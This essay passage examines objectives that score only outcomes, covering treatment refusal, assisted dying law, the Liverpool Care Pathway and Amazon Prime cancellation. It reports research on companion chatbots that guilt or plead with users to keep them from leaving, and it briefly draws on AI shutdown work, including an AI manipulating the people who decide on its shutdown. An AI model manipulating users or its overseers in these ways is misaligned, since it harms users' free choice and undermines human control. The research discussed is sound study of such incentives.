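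The physicians who saw the program's advice didn't always follow it, though. They chose the best treatment, as judged by five sepsis experts, in 56% of decisions, while always following the program would have produced it in only 32%. Physicians without advice chose it in 47%, which was not significantly different from the 56% with advice. Many who received poor advice improved on it by choosing a neighbouring dose. If a program's reward favoured delaying death, some of that bias would probably affect patients' treatment, but doctors might correct part of it.

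## People who choose to refuse treatment, to die or to leave

The sepsis programs give a death the same score whether doctors failed to save the patient or stopped treatment because the patient asked them to. Any objective that scores only final states has this limitation. Suppose two people die an hour after a doctor switches off their ventilators, one who had asked for this and one who had begged the doctor to keep going. Every measurement at the time of death may be the same, because the patients expressed their wishes earlier.

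Measuring survival can obscure the same difference. In 1979 a doctor in Ontario gave a blood transfusion to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car accident and carried a signed card refusing blood on religious grounds. She recovered, so her treatment was a success by any survival measure, but she sued the doctor and won $20,000.

### Putting a price on consent

A designer can record whether the patient agreed and give a death with consent its own cost, c. Suppose a death without consent costs 100 and survival costs nothing. These are the most that a program or a hospital can gain by interfering:

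| Cost of a death with consent (c) | Gain from blocking a refusal | Gain from obtaining consent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

The middle column is for a patient whom treatment would certainly save, and the last is for one who will die whatever happens. The two gains always add up to 100, so lowering one raises the other.

Most patients are somewhere in between. If a patient has a probability d of dying under treatment, the expected penalty for continuing treatment is 100d, while the penalty for a refusal that leads to death is c. The program gains by blocking the refusal if c is greater than 100d and by encouraging it if c is smaller. With c at 50, it would resist refusals from patients with less than a 50% risk of death and encourage them from patients with a higher risk. Soares and colleagues found the same two failures in scores for shutdown. No single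 value of c can prevent both failures here, because patients' risks vary widely.

Leaving refusals out of a survival rate still sets a value for c, because an excluded patient counts as average, like a cut-off answer in DAPO. At a hospital where 10% of patients die, c is therefore 10.

A hospital can interfere in either way without using force. It can block a refusal by putting off the conversation, as the Newark team did, or get one by describing the pain ahead in detail and the chance of recovery in a single sentence.

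### The right to refuse treatment

In England and Wales, an adult with mental capacity can refuse any treatment, even if the refusal will lead to death. A person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors must assume that a patient has capacity unless there is evidence otherwise. An unwise choice alone isn't enough, so whether a refusal is valid depends on how the patient reached it.

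A hospital that doesn't want to accept a refusal can still question the patient's capacity or delay. Ms B, whose name the court kept private, was paralysed from the neck down and depended on a ventilator, which she asked her doctors to switch off. An independent assessment in August 2001 found that she had capacity. Her doctors, who had come to know her well, felt unable to switch it off and offered to wean her off it gradually instead. In March 2002 the High Court ruled that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully since August. She moved to another hospital, where doctors switched off the ventilator, and she died in April. Her first doctors were strongly reluctant to end her life even though they had no survival target to meet, and a target would have made them more reluctant.

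People who expect to lose capacity can refuse treatment in advance. In England and Wales, an advance decision to refuse life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. It stops being valid if the person later does something clearly inconsistent with it.

Philosophers disagree about how much authority an advance directive should have. In 1993 Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. He argued that if she had earlier refused life-saving treatment for this stage of her illness, doctors should respect the refusal because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should protect Margo's current interests, since she was enjoying her life. Advance directives can also become outdated, because many seriously ill patients change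 their goals within months.

### Withholding and withdrawing treatment

Most medical guidance treats *withholding* a treatment (never starting it) and *withdrawing* it (stopping it later) as morally equivalent. One argument for this is that doctors who can't stop a treatment have a reason not to try it. Suppose a treatment has a 20% chance of a recovery worth 10 to the patient and an 80% chance of leaving the patient in a state worth −5, and that stopping is worth 0. If doctors can withdraw the treatment when it fails, trying it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. If they can't, trying it is worth 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so patients who would have recovered may never get the treatment.

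Daniel Sulmasy and Jeremy Sugarman argued in 1994 that withholding treatment and withdrawing it are not always morally equivalent. They said a patient already receiving an effective treatment has a claim to continue it that a patient still waiting for it doesn't have. Their objection matters most when doctors want to give one patient's ventilator to another. It isn't a reason to keep treating a patient who asks to stop, because patients can give up their own claims.

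Religious critics draw the line elsewhere, between withholding treatment and interrupting it. A 2005 Israeli law lets doctors refrain from starting or renewing treatment for a dying patient who doesn't want it, but forbids them to interrupt continuous treatment such as ventilation. The law's drafters proposed putting timers on ventilators, so that each period of ventilation would end by itself and doctors would only have to decide whether to start another. The patient's final state would be the same as if a doctor had switched the machine off. People who find the timer absurd probably think only the outcome and the patient's wishes matter, while those who accept it think what the doctor does matters too.

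### The dispute over assisted dying

In assisted dying, a doctor provides or administers a drug that ends the patient's life. The main argument for it appeals to *autonomy*, a person's right to make the most important decisions about their own life. In 1997 six philosophers, including Dworkin and John Rawls, put this argument to the US Supreme Court. They argued that if a patient on a ventilator may choose to die by having it switched off, a dying patient who doesn't need a ventilator should also be able to choose death. The court answered that a patient who refuses treatment dies of the disease, while a patient who takes a lethal drug dies of the drug, and that the doctor's intention may also differ.

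Opponents who believe in the *sanctity of life* hold that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally. This doesn't commit them to prolonging every life. The legal scholar John Keown, who defends the view, accepts that doctors may stop a treatment that is futile or too burdensome. He asks whether the treatment is worthwhile, not whether the patient's life is. Keown uses the word *vitalism* for the belief that doctors must preserve life whatever the pain or cost. A program that maximizes survival behaves as vitalism requires, although hardly anyone on either side of this dispute holds that belief.

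Many disability-rights campaigners oppose assisted dying. They argue that people who ask to die may lack decent housing, care or company, and that doctors may too readily accept a disabled person's wish to die when they would try to prevent a non-disabled person's suicide. In 2025 a United Nations committee on disability rights urged Canada to stop offering assisted dying to people who aren't close to death. Some disabled people disagree and regard being denied the choice as discrimination.

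In 2022 Canada's veterans' department found that an employee had inappropriately raised assisted dying with four veterans, so the possibility that institutions might encourage consent isn't purely theoretical. Health services may also save money when patients die sooner. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated in 2020 that assisted dying, including a planned expansion, would reduce provincial health spending by a net $149 million in 2021. That is a tiny share of the total, and the office warned against reading the estimate as a reason to promote assisted dying. Neither example shows that cost has influenced anyone's death. But an objective that counted savings and gave no penalty for deaths that patients had consented to would reward persuading patients to die.

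Having the choice can also benefit people who never use it. In *UK End of Life Bill*, Nugent (2026) describes how his wife Anne, who had cancer, prepared to end her own life if she needed to. Once she had a plan, her quality of life "soared", and she eventually died naturally. A score based on final states can't measure this benefit of having a plan.

### The law in late 2026

Assisting a suicide is still a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons rejected a bill to legalize assisted dying by 286 votes to 270, according to the Associated Press article *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026). MPs had approved an almost identical bill the year before, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords.

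The bill would have covered adults with less than six months to live. Opponents feared that relatives might coerce vulnerable people and that the bill gave disabled people too little protection. The MP and surgeon Zubir Ahmed doubted that doctors could apply the six-month limit, saying of his own predictions, "I am as often wrong as I am right." In *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, Mullock (2026) expects the debate to continue.

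Canada has allowed *medical assistance in dying* (MAID) since 2016. To qualify, a person must have an incurable illness, be suffering intolerably and have the capacity to decide, but they don't have to be near death. Two independent assessments must confirm that they qualify (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*). They can withdraw the request at any time.

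In Canada, people whose only condition is a mental illness don't qualify for medical assistance in dying. Under current law that exclusion expires in March 2027, but a government bill, C-41, would make it indefinite. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) describes the law as balancing the autonomy of people who qualify against the protection of vulnerable people.

The bill would also let people request MAID in advance if they have an illness, such as Alzheimer's, that is likely to take away their ability to decide. Quebec has accepted such requests since 2024. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026), the person would have to meet the conditions in the request and also be suffering intolerably when the time came. A contented patient like Margo wouldn't qualify under that rule, whatever she had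 written earlier.

MPs voted 225 to 89 in November to send the bill to committee. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that some MPs want to vote on the bill's two parts separately. The bill was still before Parliament in early December. By then, the Euthanasia Prevention Coalition's *Bill C-41, “Medical Assistance in Dying Safeguards Act”* (2026) had announced a press conference about it by opponents, including a disability activist.

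### Hospitals paid to use a dying pathway

Newark's survival target rewarded keeping a patient alive, but some hospitals in England had the opposite incentive. The Liverpool Care Pathway was a plan for the care of people in their last days or hours. Doctors and nurses in Liverpool developed it in the late 1990s to bring the standards of a hospice to ordinary wards. Staff reviewed the patient's drugs, stopped tests and treatments that no longer helped, and concentrated on comfort. They were supposed to take patients off the pathway if they improved.

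Local health authorities paid hospitals for meeting quality targets, some of which concerned the pathway. In 2012 newspapers found through freedom of information requests that more than half of the hospital trusts that replied had received or expected payments for the pathway targets, totalling at least £12 million.

Some targets set a minimum share of dying patients who should be on the pathway. Suppose the target is 40%, and 35 of the 100 patients who die in a hospital are on it. If doctors also put ten more patients on the pathway who they think might be dying, five may die, as they would have anyway, and five recover. That makes 40 of the 100, so the hospital meets its target. The figure counts only patients who die, so misjudging the five who recovered doesn't lower it, even if stopping their treatment harmed them.

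The payments had a reasonable purpose. Many people were dying in hospital with untreated pain or pointless treatment, and managers wanted more of them to get hospice-style care. But a target for how many patients are on a plan doesn't measure whether the plan suits them, or whether anyone discussed it with them.

After complaints from families, the government asked Julia Neuberger, a rabbi and member of the House of Lords, to lead a review. Its report, *More Care, Less Pathway* (2013), found that the pathway could help people die peacefully when well-trained staff used it carefully, but that elsewhere staff had treated it as a box-ticking exercise. Some relatives learned only afterwards that doctors had put a patient on the pathway, and some described patients who were desperate for water or heavily sedated. The review stressed that doctors can't reliably tell when somebody is within days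 of death. It recommended replacing the pathway with individual care plans and ending the payments, and the government agreed.

The review didn't establish that the payments had changed any doctor's decision, and it didn't compare hospitals that received them with hospitals that didn't. It drew heavily on accounts from families and staff who chose to come forward, so it can't show how common bad care was. It also couldn't determine how many patients, if any, died earlier because of the pathway, since a patient who receives sedatives and no drip and then dies looks much the same whether the doctor's judgement was right or wrong.

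Massimo Costantini and colleagues tested the pathway in a randomized trial on 16 Italian hospital wards, published in 2014. Relatives rated care somewhat higher on the wards that introduced it, at 70.5 out of 100 compared with 63.0, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among the patients on those wards whose relatives took part, only about a third had received care according to the pathway. The trial found no sign that the pathway made care worse, although Italian staff with special training and no payment targets may have used it differently from staff on busy English wards.

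### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

A company may also record a person's choice to stop using its service only as a loss. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, can try to talk users out of leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these chatbots do when users say goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, and longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell.

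They then tested six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, each time exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers independently judged whether the chatbot's reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the farewell.

De Freitas and colleagues classed 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation and, unlike the others, sold no premium extras. That fits the idea that commercial incentives cause the behaviour, but one app is weak evidence. The researchers leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else.

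To measure the effect on people, they had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it:

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
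|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protesting that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading not to be left | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People stayed out of curiosity, and the reply did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit the app. A company that measured both engagement and cancellations would therefore see only benefits from it. Pleading was much less effective and put many people off.

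Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why any of the manipulative replies led people to send extra messages. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after such a reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. A system that counts messages would record all of these as engagement, even a message like "You can't stop me".

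The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on people who really want to leave, because the researchers decided when participants had to say goodbye. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while most of the other replies invited an answer, so part of the difference is ordinary turn-taking. But the average was 3.6 further messages, which is more than one polite reply.

Other studies suggest that apps behave similarly when a user wants to leave for good. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) told the chatbots in five companion apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most responded with sadness or asked for a reason, and Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" The researchers sent each app only one such message. They also found that four of the five apps gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe, which a chatbot's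 personality can't explain.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. When one woman tried to end hers, the chatbot threatened to kill itself, which left her afraid to try another chatbot. Another woman had second thoughts about deleting an app after her companion said an emotional goodbye. Chen and Hiniker connect such behaviour to companies' interest in keeping users. The suicide threat is poor evidence for that, because another user had based the character on one in a book who has a mental illness. The model may just have been playing the role, but the woman needed an easy way to leave in either case.

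### Cancelling Amazon Prime

A company can make it hard to leave without using a chatbot. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other services. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed people up without proper consent and had deliberately made cancelling difficult. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's epic poem about the long Trojan War. Joining could take one or two clicks, while cancelling online took at least six clicks through four pages with 15 options, many of which led the member away from cancelling.

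Business Insider reported in 2022 that cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017, after Amazon introduced the process. At that rate, 140 of every 1,000 people who would otherwise have cancelled stayed. Prime then cost $99 a year, so those 140 people would bring in almost $14,000 for each further year of membership.

Some of the people who didn't cancel Amazon Prime may have read the reminders of what they would lose and decided it was worth keeping. Others may have given up, or thought they had cancelled when they hadn't. All of them remain paying members, so we can't tell from the lower cancellation rate or the number of members how many chose to stay.

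Amazon denied breaking the law and simplified the cancellation process shortly before the FTC sued. In September 2025, days into the trial, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also requires Amazon to offer an easy way to cancel. A judge had already ruled that Amazon broke the law by taking billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms, but the case ended before the jury decided whether the cancellation process was illegal.

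### Scoring how people decide

If the final state doesn't show whether an ending was chosen or imposed, the objective has to include something about how the ending came about. One possibility is to adapt the compensating reward from work on AI shutdown. The program would receive the penalty it expected for that patient, rather than a fixed penalty for every death with consent. A refusal would carry a penalty of 30 if the patient had a 30% risk of death, and 90 if the risk was 90%. The program would then gain nothing on average by blocking or encouraging either refusal.

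The estimate has to stay up to date. If the program fixes the penalty for refusal at 30 when the patient is admitted and the risk then rises to 90%, it can reduce its expected penalty by 60 by persuading the patient to refuse. Somebody other than the hospital also has to make the estimate, because a hospital would benefit from describing every patient who refuses as low-risk. An indifferent program also has no incentive to tell patients that they are allowed to refuse, just as a compensated AI has no incentive to maintain its shutdown button.

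A designer could therefore also reward good decision-making directly. For example, a hospital might earn the same amount for every patient who understood the options and got what they chose. Assisted dying laws already divide decision-making into steps that someone can check. Nugent writes that the bill MPs rejected in September would have required two doctors to assess each request at least seven days apart, followed by a panel and a 14-day reflection period. Canada requires at least 90 days for the assessment if the person isn't near death.

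Such steps have drawbacks. A waiting period gives people time to change their minds, but it also prolongs the suffering of those who don't, and some will die or lose capacity before it ends. In 2021, Canada dropped a ten-day wait for people near death. Staff can also fill in the form for a check without carrying it out. The Liverpool Care Pathway's forms prompted staff to talk to patients and relatives, but some ticked the boxes without having the conversation. Interviews with a random sample of patients or relatives would be harder to fake than a form.

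A simpler change for a chatbot is to give no reward for messages sent after the user says goodbye. The 3.6 extra messages in the experiment would then have been worthless to the company. The company would still have an incentive to prolong the conversation before the farewell. Chen and Hiniker describe companions that ended every message with another question, so that users never reached a natural place to stop. The rule would also miss most exits, because most conversations have no explicit farewell. Asking users the next day whether they had stayed longer than they wanted would catch more.

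Companies can also test whether leaving is as easy as joining. In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule requiring subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start, but a federal court struck it down the following year because the agency had skipped a procedural step. Counting clicks is a crude test, because cancelling in six clicks can be more pleasant than hunting for a single hidden button. A better test is to ask a group of people to cancel and record how many succeed on the first attempt.

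### Giving the decision to someone with no stake

The other fix is to let an outsider decide whether a choice is genuine. In Ms B's case, the judge who examined her capacity had the advantage of not having cared for her for a year. Canadian law requires the two people who assess a MAID request to be independent of each other, and neither may knowingly stand to gain from the death.

An outsider reduces the incentive to interfere but doesn't remove it. Suppose a program gains 100 from a consent that it obtained by manipulation, and a reviewer detects 90% of such cases. Manipulating is still worth 10 on average if nothing happens when the reviewer catches it. A penalty of F for being caught makes manipulation unprofitable when 0.9F is more than 10, so F must be above about 11. If the reviewer detects only half of the cases, F must be above 100. A program that is good at persuading patients may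 also be good at persuading reviewers, or at choosing patients whose consent will look convincing. (A shutdown-seeking AI poses a similar problem, because it may manipulate the people who decide when to switch it off.)

Newark had an ethics team, but nobody told it about the transplant patients. A reviewer who only sees cases that the hospital refers will rarely see a refusal that the hospital has ignored, so patients and families need a way to contact the reviewer directly. Even a reviewer who is independent of the score may not be neutral. Some may have strong views about assisted dying, and both supporters and opponents worry about who would serve on such panels.

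Somebody must also decide what happens during the review. A company can stop charging a customer at the first request to cancel and sort out any mistake later, because rejoining is easy. A chatbot can likewise let a user leave, because the user can return the next day. A hospital can't undo a death, so it has good reason to continue treatment until it is reasonably sure that a refusal is valid. But continuing also does harm that can't be undone, and in Ms B's case treatment went on for more than seven months after the assessment that should have settled the matter.
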